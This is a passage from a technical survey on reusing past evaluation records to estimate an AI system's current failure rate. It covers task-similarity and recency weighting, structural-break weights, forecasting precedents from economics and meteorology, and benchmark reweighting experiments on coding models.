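Kpotufe and Martinet use $\gamma$ to work out how useful old labels are for predicting a yes-or-no outcome on each present task. If the present tasks cover their region fairly evenly and the behaviour rate changes at most in proportion to the distance between tasks, $N$ old labels are as useful as about $N^{(2+d)/(2+d+\gamma)}$ fresh ones, ignoring constant factors. In two dimensions, 1,000 old labels are as useful as 1,000 fresh ones at $\gamma = 0$, about 100 at $\gamma = 2$ and about 32 at $\gamma = 4$. No method can do better in general, even if it uses exact knowledge of both task distributions, so collecting more ungraded present tasks cannot make up for poor overlap between old and present tasks.

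The requirements are weaker for an overall rate, because a region with few past records matters only in proportion to the present tasks in it. Viel drops the condition that the old density stay above a fixed level, and instead mainly requires that the average density ratio over present tasks be finite. In the running example, that average is $\sum_x p(x)^2/q(x) \approx 2.18$. Dividing 1,000 by it gives 459, the same quantity that Kish's formula calculates.

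The condition allows present tasks to be more extreme than old ones, up to a point. Suppose the number of steps in an agent task is exponentially distributed, with a mean of 10 in the old records. If the present mean is 15, the average ratio is 1.33 and Kish's value for 1,000 records is 750. At a mean of 19, Kish's value falls to 190, and at 20 the average ratio becomes infinite. Kish's formula would not clearly show this, because it still gives a value of at least 1 for any actual set of weights.

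Beyond that point, a smoother behaviour rate no longer improves the guarantee. Viel considers a weaker condition in which the old density enters the average only through its power $a$, for some $a$ below 1. Under this condition, no estimator can guarantee a mean squared error that falls faster than about $N^{-a}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. At $a = 1/2$, 1,000 records reduce the error roughly as much as 32 would if it fell as $1/N$.

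Nearest-neighbour methods always find some record to copy, so Viel's estimator enters a zero when the neighbours are too far away. That is harmless in a proof about large samples, but for a failure rate it would count every task without a close match as a success. A developer would do better to report the share of such tasks. If that share is 5 per cent and the estimated failure rate on the rest is 5 per cent, the overall rate could be from 4.75 to 9.75 per cent, before counting any other error.

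New grades help most where old and present tasks overlap little, and Kpotufe and Martinet adapt a rule from earlier work by Berlind and Urner to choose which present tasks to grade. For each present task, the developer finds the $2k$ nearest tasks among the old and present tasks combined. If at least $k$ of them have grades, the present task does not need one. Otherwise, the developer grades it.

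In the running example, with 1,000 old records and 1,000 present tasks, 70 per cent of all short questions have a grade, so the rule would require no new grades for them. Only 40 per cent of coding tasks and 20 per cent of agent tasks have one. Grading half of each would take about 50 new grades for coding and 150 for agent tasks. If behaviour has not changed, pooling those 200 grades with the old records lowers the standard error from 1.27 to 0.85 points. Using only 200 new cases drawn at random would give a standard error of 1.61 points.

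## Which past periods to use: theory of recency and recurrence

The calculations so far weighted records by task and ignored their age. Using only records from a recent window leaves a small sample, but it gives some protection against changes that task weights miss, known or unknown, because few of those changes will have happened within the window.

### Choosing the length of the window

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, put a bound on the error of any such window. Let $R_j$ be the behaviour rate in period $j$, with $t$ the present period. Let $\bar y_\ell$ be the plain average over the latest $\ell$ periods, which contain $n_\ell$ records with average variance $\sigma_\ell^2$. For outcomes between 0 and 1 and a window of at least two records, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

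$$|\bar y_\ell - R_t| \;\le\; \max_{j \text{ in window}} |R_j - R_t| \;+\; \sigma_\ell\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n_\ell}} + \frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{3\,n_\ell}.$$

The maximum is the bias term, the largest gap between the present rate and the rate in any period of the window. The other terms allow for chance and shrink as the window gets longer.

Nobody can minimise this sum directly, because the rates in it are unknown. Han and colleagues get round this by comparing windows with one another:

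1. For each window length $\ell$, compute the average $\bar y_\ell$ and an allowance for chance $A_\ell$, using the variance of the records themselves.
2. Compare $\bar y_\ell$ with the average of every shorter window $i$. Subtract both allowances from the difference, and take the largest remainder as the estimated bias, or zero if no remainder is positive:
$$\hat B_\ell = \max_{i\le \ell}\big(|\bar y_\ell-\bar y_i| - A_\ell - A_i\big)_+ .$$
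3. Use the window with the smallest $\hat B_\ell + A_\ell$.

If the rate has been constant, the averages over a long window and a short one should differ only by chance. A larger difference means that the older records are moving the long average away from the current rate.

The guarantee is an oracle inequality, which compares the algorithm with someone who knows all the true rates. With high probability, the error is at most the smallest value of the bound over all windows, multiplied by a constant and a logarithmic factor. If the rate changed sharply some time ago and has been steady since, the algorithm does as well, up to those factors, as if it had been given the date of the change.

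Those factors can be large in practice. For example, suppose a very long history with a failure rate of 2 per cent is followed by a stretch at 6 per cent, and the outcomes match these rates exactly. With the settings from Han and colleagues' experiments ($\delta = 0.1$ and no third term), the gap of 4 points exceeds the allowances only after about 210 records at the new rate. After 845 new records, the algorithm picks a window of about 2,800 records and estimates a failure rate of 3.2 per cent. The 845 new records alone would have given 6 per cent, with a standard error of 0.8 points.

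Han and colleagues tested the adaptive method by using it to choose between prediction models. When the task was to estimate the weekly share of deep-learning papers among machine-learning preprints, its average squared error was 0.0024, compared with 0.0017 for the best fixed window (64 weeks) and 0.0067 for a one-week window. On apartment prices in Dubai, where conditions changed more abruptly, its error was 0.071, compared with 0.069 for the best window (four months) and 0.095 for the whole history. The method did not beat the best window in either case, but it did better than the worst without anyone having to identify that window in advance.

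Other methods share this aim. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) also checks each window against all shorter ones, and keeps the longest that shows no significant shift. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) uses no explicit window. It uses wavelet denoising, a signal-processing technique that separates real movements from noise.

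### What drift does to the value of old records

Suppose that the behaviour rate can move by at most $\Delta$ from one period to the next, and that each period supplies one record. A window of $\ell$ periods then has a bias of at most $(\ell-1)\Delta$ and a chance error of about $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, ignoring constants. Balancing the two gives

$$\ell^* \propto \Delta^{-2/3}, \qquad \text{error} \propto \Delta^{1/3}.$$

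With a drift of 0.001 per period, the best window is of order 100 records and the error is of order 0.1, or ten percentage points. Using the actual spread of outcomes for a failure rate of 5 per cent shortens the window to about 23 records and lowers the error bound to about 7 points, which is still more than the rate itself. A longer history does not help, but having more records per period does. With 100 records in each period, the best window is five periods and the bound falls to about 1.4 points. Slower drift reduces the error only gradually, since $\Delta$ must fall eightfold to halve it.

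Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift*, prove that no estimator can improve on these exponents if the limit on each step is all that is known about the drift. They also point out that this limit is pessimistic, because it allows for a rate that moves the same way every time and so could be $100\,\Delta$ from where it started after 100 steps. In one of their examples, the distribution changes by $\Delta$ at every step but stays within $\Delta$ of every earlier distribution. Old data then stay useful indefinitely, and the achievable error is of order $\Delta$, or 0.001 instead of 0.1 in the example above.

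A behaviour rate that rises at weekends and falls again on Mondays is a milder case of the same thing. It changes constantly but has no long-term trend. Han and colleagues leave such seasonal patterns, and the use of the more distant past, to future work.

### When conditions come back

Suppose a system's failure rate alternates monthly between 2 per cent and 6 per cent. There are 100 records from each of twelve months, and the failure rate in the latest month is 6 per cent.

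| Records used | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Root mean squared error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest month | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Latest three months | −1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| All twelve months | −2.0 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Exponentially decaying weights, best rate | −1.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| The six 6 per cent months | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The best recent window is three months, but its error is still almost twice that of the six matching months. A scheme based only on age cannot include the next useful month without also including a 2 per cent month. The adaptive algorithm would not help either. Its allowance for chance variation in a single month is nearly 6 points, so it would attribute the 2-point gap between the latest month and the yearly average to chance and use all twelve months.

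Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, study a mean that changes $S$ times over $T$ observations but takes only $M$ different values. If a forecaster starts afresh after each change, the total error grows as $\sigma\sqrt{ST}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise. If the forecaster pools all earlier stretches with the same mean, the error grows as $\sigma\sqrt{MT}$. Matching therefore makes the error depend on the number of distinct values rather than the number of changes. In the example, twelve stretches share two rates, so the standard error from one month is $\sqrt{12/2}\approx 2.4$ times the standard error from six.

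### Recognising the regime

The last row of the table assumes that the developer can tell which months match from features such as the calendar, without looking at the failures. If the task mix explains the alternation, task weights already account for it and period weights add little. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows in simulations that the choice of feature matters a lot. Weighting by calendar position worked better than weighting by a similarity score computed from the data's recent fluctuations, provided the cycle length was known. With a wrong cycle length of 24 steps, calendar weighting did nothing, because every regime lasted a whole multiple of 24 steps. Under gradual drift, no weighting helped much.

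Using the failures themselves to classify months introduces errors. If a developer labels every month with four or more failures as a 6 per cent month, they will mislabel about one in seven 2 per cent months, and about one in seven 6 per cent months, by chance alone. Each 2 per cent month wrongly included in a set of six lowers the estimate by 0.7 percentage points.

Gafni and colleagues use outcomes to decide which past periods to reuse. Their algorithm cuts the history into blocks wherever it detects a change, then pools the current block with past blocks whose averages are compatible with it. Some blocks will contain records from a short regime that the detector missed. The bias this causes may be small, but it recurs each time the block is reused, so the algorithm limits each block's total influence and then retires the block. Gafni and colleagues prove that their method gets the full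 benefit of reuse only if the number of changes grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$, and that no other method can avoid this condition.

The reason is that changes take time to detect. Detecting a shift of size $g$ takes on the order of $(\sigma^2/g^2)\ln(1/\delta)$ records, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of missing it. For a shift of 4 points and a 5 per cent chance of missing it, that is roughly 100 records, a full month's worth. The thresholds in the proof require even more evidence. With 1,200 records in all, two months of 100 records each would pass as compatible even if one had no failures and the other had only failures. Gafni and colleagues also tested the algorithm on real data, a year of readings from an electronic nose, after choosing its parameters on earlier days. It beat both starting afresh and an average that discounted readings by age. However, they had arranged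 the readings so that three gas concentrations kept recurring, which guaranteed that there were relevant past readings to reuse.

Financial data are a less artificial test. In *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage* (2026), records from earlier periods of market stress improved forecasts during new stress more than records that were simply older, so age alone does not explain the gain. Separate tests are needed to show whether a deployed chatbot's behaviour varies from week to week in a way that recurs.

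### The best weights after a break

Matching is all or nothing: a month counts fully or not at all. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, a working paper from the Dutch central bank, ask which weights would minimise the mean squared error if the forecaster knew when the mean had changed and by how much. With a single break, every record within a regime gets the same weight, and the weights differ only between regimes:

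$$\frac{w_{\text{new}}}{w_{\text{old}}} = 1 + N_{\text{old}}\,\lambda^2,$$

where $N_{\text{old}}$ is the number of records from before the break and $\lambda$ is the size of the break divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

Suppose 1,000 records come from a period with a 2 per cent failure rate and 100 from the present one, at 6 per cent. With a standard deviation of about 0.2, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and the ratio is 41. The old records still receive a fifth of the total weight. This introduces a bias of 0.8 points but reduces the overall error from 2.0 to 1.8 points. Some bias is worth accepting here because there are only 100 present records. In the alternating example, the same calculation gives each record from a 2 per cent month about a seventeenth of the weight of a record from a matching month. This reduces the error only from 0.97 to 0.94 points, so dropping the other months would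 be almost as accurate.

With two breaks there are three regimes. If the earlier two contain $N_1$ and $N_2$ records and differ from the present by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the weights per record are proportional to

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{earliest:}\quad & 1 + N_2\lambda_2^2 - N_2\lambda_1\lambda_2\\
\text{middle:}\quad & 1 + N_1\lambda_1^2 - N_1\lambda_1\lambda_2\\
\text{latest:}\quad & 1 + N_1\lambda_1^2 + N_2\lambda_2^2 .
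\end{aligned}$$

If the earliest regime has the same rate as the present one, $\lambda_1$ is zero and the top and bottom lines are equal. A record from a regime that has returned is then exactly as informative as one from today, however old it is, which is the simplest argument for similarity weights.

The formula can also give the oldest records more weight than the newest. In an example from Pesaran and colleagues, three successive regimes have 30, 30 and 40 observations. The earliest mean is half a standard deviation below the present one, and the middle mean is one and a half standard deviations above it. The weights are then in the ratio 91 to 31 to 76, because the downward bias of the oldest records offsets the upward bias of the middle ones. If both earlier means are on the same side of the present mean, some weights can be negative. No similarity kernel would produce weights like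 these, since a kernel weights each record by its distance from the present, regardless of whether the errors of different records cancel.

All of this requires knowing the size and date of each break, and estimates of both tend to be poor, so Pesaran and colleagues also derive weights for a single break that is equally likely to have happened at any time. For record $t$ of $T$, the weight is roughly proportional to $-\ln(1-t/T)$, which rises smoothly towards the present. With 100 records, the latest gets about 6.6 times the weight of the one in the middle. The weights have no sharp step between regimes because they average over all possible break dates. In forecasts of economic growth in nine industrial countries, they did better than weights based on estimated break dates.

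### Weights that fade with age

Giving records gradually less weight as they age is therefore reasonable when we don't know when things changed. Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, treat the common versions as one family of kernels that weight data by age: a flat window, exponential decay and a triangle that falls linearly to zero. They choose the bandwidth that would have given the best forecasts in the past.

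This works for many kinds of change, but it reacts slowly to a sudden one, because most of the past forecasts in the check date from before the break. For a flat window, the chosen window tends to switch to the new regime only after about $\sqrt{3T}/\lambda$ records. With 1,200 records and a jump from 2 to 6 per cent, that is about 300. Giraitis and colleagues also warn that steadily decreasing weights may be wrong if regimes come and go, and they propose weights with no fixed shape for such cases. Computing these weights first requires an estimate of how the mean has moved.

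*Don't Look Back in Anger* (Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann, 2026) derives the weights that give the strongest guarantee about the whole distribution of the next outcome when all we know is that older data may have drifted further. The weights balance Kish's effective sample size against the average drift of the weighted records. They decrease as records get older, reaching zero at a finite age. In the basic case, where possible drift grows in proportion to age, they decrease linearly, forming a triangle.

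Triangular weights have a small advantage over a flat window. A long flat window with an effective size of $N$ records has an average age of about $N/2$, and exponential weights can have the same effective size and average age. A triangle with that effective size has an average age of about $4N/9$, or 11 per cent less. Keehan and colleagues prove that, across a range of drift patterns, a well-tuned triangle does at least as well as the other two and reaches about 98 per cent of the best possible value of their criterion. When drift is moderate, the best support length and the resulting error still scale with the drift to the powers $-2/3$ and $1/3$ respectively. The shape of the fade therefore matters much less than its length, and neither makes up for leaving out a regime that has returned.

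### Combining age and similarity

A developer may want to favour records that are both similar and recent. Vogt (2012), in *Nonparametric regression for locally stationary time series*, analyses an estimator that does this by multiplying kernels. It is the Nadaraya-Watson formula with an additional factor for time. With $x$ for the task, $s$ for the state of the period (such as the season or the available tools) and $t$ for the date, the weight of record $i$ is

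$$w_i \;\propto\; K_h\big(d(x,x_i)\big)\; K_b\big(d(s,s_i)\big)\; K_a(t-t_i).$$

Few records keep much weight. If 10 per cent of the 1,200 records from the twelve months are agent tasks, only 60 records are agent tasks from matching months.

Vogt shows that letting the behaviour rate change smoothly over time raises the number of records needed as much as adding one more dimension to the tasks. At the precision used in the earlier table of dimensions, that means about four times as many records. Fewer are needed if each feature makes a separate contribution to the behaviour rate. The error in estimating the contributions then shrinks with more records as fast as it would with two dimensions, however many features there are.

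A developer cares only about the present, which is the end of the record. There are no later records to offset the errors from earlier ones, so a steady trend biases the estimate in one direction. Vogt's error rates do not cover this case, and he suggests one-sided or specially corrected kernels for forecasting.

The bandwidth for age also has to suit how often the regimes recur. In the alternating example, if the weight of the matching months halves with every month of age, the standard error rises from 1.0 to 1.8 points and most of the benefit of recurrence is lost. With a half-life of six months, the standard error rises only to 1.04 points. This slower decay also gives some protection against drift. If the failure rate in the matching months has been rising by 0.2 points a month, the total error is 1.3 points, compared with 1.4 under equal weights.

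## The record of similarity weighting in economic and weather forecasting

Economists and weather forecasters have used similarity weights for decades, and they can check each forecast against what happened. Most of their tests are backtests, in which the forecaster picks a past date, makes a forecast from the data up to then, and compares it with the outcome. The results are mixed and depend heavily on the baseline.

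The usual baseline in economics is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), which predicts next month's value from this month's, using one relationship fitted to all past months. It is harder to beat than an average of all past values because it uses the latest value.

### Weighting past months by economic conditions

Marcellino, Kapetanios and Dendramis (2020), in *A Similarity-Based Approach for Macroeconomic Forecasting*, kept the autoregression but weighted each past month with a Gaussian kernel. A month gets more weight the closer its value of a "trigger variable", such as the recent change in the series or the price of oil, is to the present value. If the trigger is the date, the weights depend only on a month's age, as in the weighting Kapetanios had earlier studied with Giraitis and Price. If the trigger is an economic variable, a month in 1975 can get more weight than last month.

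They tried two ways of choosing the bandwidth. The first uses the value that would have given the best forecasts over the last few months. The second uses the value that would have given the best forecasts at past dates when the trigger variable was most like today's. The second method partly solves a problem with ordinary cross-validation, which tunes the weights for typical past conditions instead of present ones. The second method was slightly but fairly consistently more accurate when the trigger was the series' own change over the past quarter.

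Their simulations show how much accuracy forecasters can lose when they must estimate the similarity setting from past data. On artificial data that followed similarity weights, a forecaster who knew the correct setting had a mean squared error 26 per cent below that of AR(1), while one who had to estimate it had an error at best 11 per cent below. On data that jumped between two regimes, a kernel on a trigger variable reduced the error by 9 to 12 per cent and a kernel on age by 3 to 5 per cent, while a model designed for such jumps reduced it by 18 per cent.

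Marcellino and colleagues then forecast 14 monthly US series, including employment, inflation and interest rates, from 1980 to 2017. A similarity method had the lowest error on 10 of the 14, but they tried about 40 versions on each series, so one would often come first by luck. Following a single version across all the series is a fairer test. They recommend using a smoothed change in the series as the trigger and tuning on similar past dates, although they chose this approach after seeing the results. The table shows one such version on the 13 series for which they report it. Errors are mean squared errors relative to AR(1), so a value below 1 is an improvement.

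| Method | Median relative error | Series on which it beat AR(1) |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) with weights by age | 1.04 | 2 of 13 |
| AR(1) with similarity weights | 0.94 | 12 of 13 |
| ARMA(1,1), no weights | 0.92 | 11 of 13 |
| ARMA(1,1) with similarity weights | 0.92 | 10 of 13 |

Similarity weights clearly beat weights by age, and they beat the full-history AR(1) on nearly every series, though usually by a small margin. The third row compares the similarity-weighted AR(1) with ARMA(1,1), which adds a term for last month's forecast error to AR(1) and treats all past months equally. ARMA(1,1) was more accurate on eight series and less accurate on four. Adding similarity weights to ARMA(1,1) made its forecasts better on four series and worse on seven. A slightly better model of the whole history therefore helped at least as much as reweighting it. A developer with evaluation records should likewise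 compare similarity weights with a simple model that predicts failure from features of the task, fitted to all the records.

Similarity weighting did well in recessions, but so did several other methods, which qualifies its reputation for doing well in crises. For payroll employment, the best similarity method cut mean squared error by 69 per cent relative to AR(1), but weighting by age cut it by 63 per cent and simply repeating last month's growth rate cut it by 65 per cent. Almost any method that reacted quickly would have helped. Similarity made more of a difference for the unemployment rate, where the best version cut the error by 51 per cent and weighting by age by 36 per cent, although a model with gradually drifting coefficients cut it by 55 per cent. These comparisons are imprecise because the data include few recession months. The best similarity method differed significantly from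 AR(1) on only one series in recessions, compared with five over the whole period.

Marcellino and colleagues also mention that in 1990 Diebold and Nason forecast ten exchange rates against the dollar using locally weighted regression, a close relative of the kernel method, and found no gain in accuracy.

### Learning which features matter

A single trigger variable leaves the forecaster to decide what counts as similar. The empirical-similarity model, developed by Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler among others, estimates this from the data. It predicts an outcome as a weighted average of other outcomes, with

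$$w_i \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_m a_m\,(x_m - x_{i,m})^2\Big),$$

where $x_m$ is the present value of feature $m$ and $x_{i,m}$ is its value in record $i$. This is the Nadaraya-Watson formula with a separate bandwidth for each feature. The coefficients $a_m$ are the values that make the observed outcomes most likely. If $a_m$ is zero, the feature has no effect on the weights. A developer could use the same approach to find out whether the length of a prompt matters for matching or only its subject, but each added coefficient takes more data to estimate.

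One extension gives each regime its own average level. In simulations where the regime kept changing, the extended model was the most accurate of those compared when each value depended strongly on the one before. When that dependence was weak, a three-regime switching model did better. The version without regimes was never the most accurate. The extended model also did well on US recession quarters that were left out when fitting it, but the fit used data from after those recessions, which no forecaster would have had at the time.

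### Giving more weight to past recessions

Artemova, Blasques and colleagues (2025), in *On the use of flexible rolling-window estimation and forecasting*, tested a simpler form of matching. They forecast the growth of US industrial production in the 2008–09 recession (January 2008 to June 2009), giving months from earlier recessions more weight than other months. They set the ratio of the weights beforehand, choosing the value that gave the best forecasts for 2000–2007, which included one short recession.

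The table gives their root mean squared errors relative to an unweighted fit to the same history. The four models differ in how many past months they use as predictors and whether they include data on individual industrial sectors.

| Model | 50 years of data, 1 month ahead | 50 years, 3 months ahead | 25 years, 1 month ahead | 25 years, 3 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.12 | 0.84 |
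| More past months | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| Sector data | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Sector data, more past months | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1.10 | 0.97 |

With 50 years of data, the weights improved the forecasts every time. They beat the best single recent window in all eight comparisons, although in one the gain was only half a per cent. With 25 years of data, they made the forecasts worse in five of eight cases, though none of those losses was statistically significant.

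A likely reason is that the shorter history contains fewer recessions. The 50 years up to 1999 contain eight recessions and 85 recession months, while the last 25 of those years contain three recessions and the end of a fourth, 33 months in all. With so few examples, the tuning also produced more extreme weights. In the one-month AR(1) forecasts, a recession month counted 35 times as much as another month with the shorter history and 15 times as much with the longer one. By Kish's formula, the effective sample size is about 50 months out of 300 with the shorter history and about 160 out of 600 with the longer one.

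The gains were sometimes larger for other series. For the unemployment rate, weighting past recessions lowered the one-month AR(1) error by 39 per cent relative to using the full history and by 33 per cent relative to the best recent window. For payroll employment, the reductions were 38 and 4 per cent, so a well-chosen recent window would have achieved most of the gain.

All these forecasts come from a single recession, so they are closer to one trial than to 18. They also rely on the forecaster knowing that a recession was under way, but the committee that dates US recessions announced only in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. Artemova and colleagues suggest using a forecast of the recession when the official date is not yet available, but a wrong forecast would put the extra weight on the wrong months.

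During the expansion of 2002–07, similarity weights lowered errors by only 2 to 3 per cent. Most months in the record are expansion months, so an unweighted fit already suits an expansion. Similarly, if the task mix in an evaluation record has hardly changed, weighting should barely change the estimate and may only add noise.

For the COVID-19 recession, the team instead gave older data less weight. This lowered the error on a daily index of economic policy uncertainty by 24 per cent compared with using all the data equally. Using only the most recent data, with the best window length, did equally well, so most of the benefit after a sudden change came from dropping old data.

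### Similar markets and later returns

In *Regimes*, Mulliner, Harvey and colleagues (2026) tested a nearest-neighbour method, which finds past markets that resemble the present one, on six stock-market factors from 1985 to 2024. Each factor is a portfolio of bets on a characteristic such as company size or recent price gains.

The method compares months on seven variables. LeCompte, in *History Rhymes Premium?*, lists them as the level of the US stock market, the gap between long and short interest rates, the prices of oil and copper, the short-term interest rate, expected stock-market volatility, and the correlation between stocks and bonds. Mulliner and colleagues take the change in each variable over a year, divide it by its usual variation over the past decade, and cap it at three standard deviations either way. They then do the following each month:

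1. Compute the distance between the present month and every past month $i$, $d_i = \sqrt{\sum_v (x_{i,v}-x_{\text{now},v})^2}$, where $v$ runs over the seven variables.
2. Leave out the latest 36 months, so that the method does not simply follow recent trends.
3. Take the closest fifth of past months and find each factor's average return in the months that followed them.
4. Buy the factor if that average is positive, and bet against it if it is negative.

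They repeated this with the other fifths. The closest fifth gave the best results and the most distant fifth the worst. A portfolio that followed the signals from the closest fifth and did the opposite of those from the most distant fifth had a Sharpe ratio (its average return divided by its volatility) of 0.82. LeCompte notes that this ratio is before trading costs.

That result shows that similarity contained some information about returns, but not that using it beat using the full history. These factors usually earned money, so an average over all past months would normally have produced a buy signal. In *Regimes, systematic models and the power of prediction* (2025), a summary of the work, Mulliner and colleagues report that holding all six factors throughout did slightly better than following the closest fifth of months, though with much larger losses in crises. Because they deliberately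 left out the latest three years, the result for the closest fifth is little evidence of how similarity compares with recency.

Mulliner and most of the co-authors work or have worked at Man Group, which manages investments for clients. Harvey is a professor at Duke University and has advised the firm since 2005, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017). The results may still be right, but these commercial ties give more reason than usual to want outsiders to test them on later data. The researchers also chose the seven variables, the one-year change, the fifths and the 36-month gap, which gave them room to find a version that worked.

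### Why the whole atmosphere never repeats

In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily observations for pairs of similar atmospheric states, known as analogues. He found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones", even though weather looks ideal for matching. The laws of physics stay the same, seasons return, and forecasters have long records.

A longer record would not have helped much. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article on a US government climate site, cites a 1994 calculation by Van den Dool that it would take about $10^{30}$ years to find two observed flow patterns that match to within measurement error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere.

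Close matches are rare for the same reason that nearest neighbours are distant in high dimensions. Suppose a past day has a one in ten chance of matching today on each of several independent features. A match on three features turns up about once in 1,000 days, and a match on ten about once in 27 million years. Weather over a hemisphere varies in many more than ten ways.

Looser matches are less reliable because small differences in a fluid quickly grow into large ones. The climate article describes a forecast of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, based on the six most similar past cases. Those cases later developed very differently from one another. A more sophisticated way of choosing them would have reduced the spread only slightly, because the record contains too few close matches. Any criteria for similarity also leave out something relevant.

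Evaluation records have a comparable problem on long agent tasks. Two runs may start from nearly the same request and diverge after a different search result or a failed command. The record of an earlier run can still help estimate how often such tasks fail, but it is poor evidence about any particular run.

When good matches were scarce, Van den Dool proposed combining several past weather patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient, so that together they resemble the present pattern. These constructed analogues were clearly better than natural ones in at least one application, inferring surface weather in the United States from air-pressure patterns at the same moment. They work because the errors of different records cancel, as they do with the optimal weights after a break.

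### Matching local forecasts

The analog ensemble, a later method, avoids matching the whole atmosphere. Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic weather prediction with an analog ensemble*, start from the output of a physical weather model and use past records to correct it:

1. Run the model to forecast, say, tomorrow afternoon's wind at one weather station.
2. Search the same model's past forecasts for that station, made equally far ahead, and find those with the most similar values on a few variables.
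3. Look up what the station actually measured after each of those forecasts.
4. Use that set of measurements as the range of likely outcomes.

This is a nearest-neighbour estimate in which $x$ is a forecast and $y$ is the weather that followed. If the model predicts light wind, but the station measured strong wind after a third of similar past forecasts, the ensemble gives strong wind a probability of about one third.

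Delle Monache and colleagues tested the method on wind speed and temperature at 550 stations in the United States, up to 48 hours ahead. It did as well as or better than logistic regression, a standard statistical way of correcting a weather model. They had only 12 to 15 months of past forecasts, roughly 400 days per station, far less than the five years in which Lorenz had found no good match. Their conference abstract *Optimization of the Analog Ensemble Method* (2013) reports early signs that the method works best when the matching is fully local.

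The method needs so little data because the physical model has already reduced the state of the whole atmosphere to a few numbers that bear on the wind at one station. Past cases are needed only to estimate how far off the model tends to be when it produces similar numbers. Two days can differ greatly over Asia and still be good matches for a station in Colorado, as long as the model forecasts similar local conditions.

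### How evaluation records compare

Similarity weighting had its clearest successes when forecasters matched on a few variables and the record contained many earlier cases of the same situation. Evaluation records can more easily provide many cases of similar tasks than many similar periods. Common types of task come up every day, and a developer can grade thousands of cases in the month it takes an economist to get one new value of industrial production. Weighting by task can therefore use far more similar cases than weighting past recessions could.

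Six months of records cover 26 weekends, enough for a developer to learn whether a system's failure rate differs on weekends. But they cover at most one US tax deadline. A developer would need eight years of records to cover as many tax deadlines as the 50-year economic sample covers recessions, and ChatGPT was released only in late 2022. For yearly events, weights based on the tasks will probably work better than weights based on the calendar.

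AI systems also change more abruptly than the atmosphere does. The analog ensemble uses past forecasts from the same weather model because a new version can make different errors. An updated AI system can likewise behave differently from the version that was evaluated.

Keeping the number of variables small is the hardest condition to meet, because many of an embedding's coordinates reflect wording or subject matter that may have little to do with failure. A developer could instead match on a prediction, as the analog ensemble does. They could train a model to estimate how likely the system is to fail at a task, run that model on both the old and the present tasks, and match tasks with similar predicted risk. This would reduce the matching to one dimension.

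The predicted risks need not be accurate. Suppose a present task has a predicted risk of 5 per cent, and 16 of the 200 old tasks with about the same prediction failed. The estimate for the present task is then 8 per cent. However, the method requires that old and present tasks with the same prediction fail equally often. This could easily be untrue if, for example, the predictor sees only the user's request and present tasks involve longer files than the old ones did. The method would then match hard present tasks with easier old ones, and the estimated failure rate would be too low.

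## Experiments that reuse benchmark results for a new set of tasks

Researchers can use benchmarks to test similarity weighting on language models without waiting for conditions to change. They treat one set of graded tasks as the old records, estimate a model's score on another set without using its grades on that set, and compare the estimate with the real score.

Reusing benchmark results is convenient, but the researcher switches from one benchmark to another all at once, whereas tasks in real use drift over months. When the same fixed model answers both sets, its behaviour on a given task cannot change. Because benchmark questions have no meaningful order in time, none of these experiments includes a recent-window average. The nearest equivalent is a small fresh sample of the new tasks, which many of the studies use as their baseline.

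### Reweighting one coding benchmark to predict another

The most direct test comes from Shi and colleagues, whose method, BIS, applies density ratios to the text of coding problems. It has five steps:

1. Turn each prompt into an embedding of 768 numbers with BERT, a small language model.
2. Train two density models, one on the old prompts and one on the new. Each is an importance-weighted autoencoder, a neural network that estimates how probable a given input is.
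3. For each old prompt, divide its probability under the new-prompt model by its probability under the old-prompt model. This is the estimated density ratio.
4. Clip the weights, which means lowering every weight above the 90th percentile to the value at that percentile.
5. Rescale the weights to add up to 1, and take the weighted average of the old scores.

Shi and colleagues tried this on four versions of CodeLlama, an open model for writing code, and nine benchmarks. They merged eight of the benchmarks into one pool of 992 problems and kept the ninth, BigCodeBench, as a second pool of 1,140. They predicted each model's score on each pool from its results on the other, for a total of eight estimates. The average error was 1.1 percentage points, and the largest was 1.9.

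The score was CodeBLEU, which measures how closely generated code resembles a reference solution, not whether the code works. The researchers tested the share of problems solved at the first attempt only on the smallest model, where the errors were 2.1 and 2.2 points.

Whether an error of 1.1 points is small depends on how far apart the average scores on the two pools were. Shi and colleagues do not report the error of the unweighted source average, but it can probably be inferred from their other results. If a model scores 30 on one pool and 32 on the other, using the first average to predict the second gives an error of −2, and the reverse gives +2. Three of their comparison methods have exactly this pattern. The errors of these methods for the four models were −0.5, −2.2, −3.4 and +0.9 points in one direction, and the same with the signs reversed in the other. These methods therefore probably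 returned something very close to the plain average.

| Method | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| BIS, clipped at the 90th percentile | 1.1 |
| BIS, four other clipping levels | 2.2 to 2.8 |
| Ordinary variational autoencoder instead | 1.5 |
| Maximum entropy, linear or ridge regression (probably the plain average) | 1.7 |
| Gaussian mixture with 80 components instead | 29.0 |

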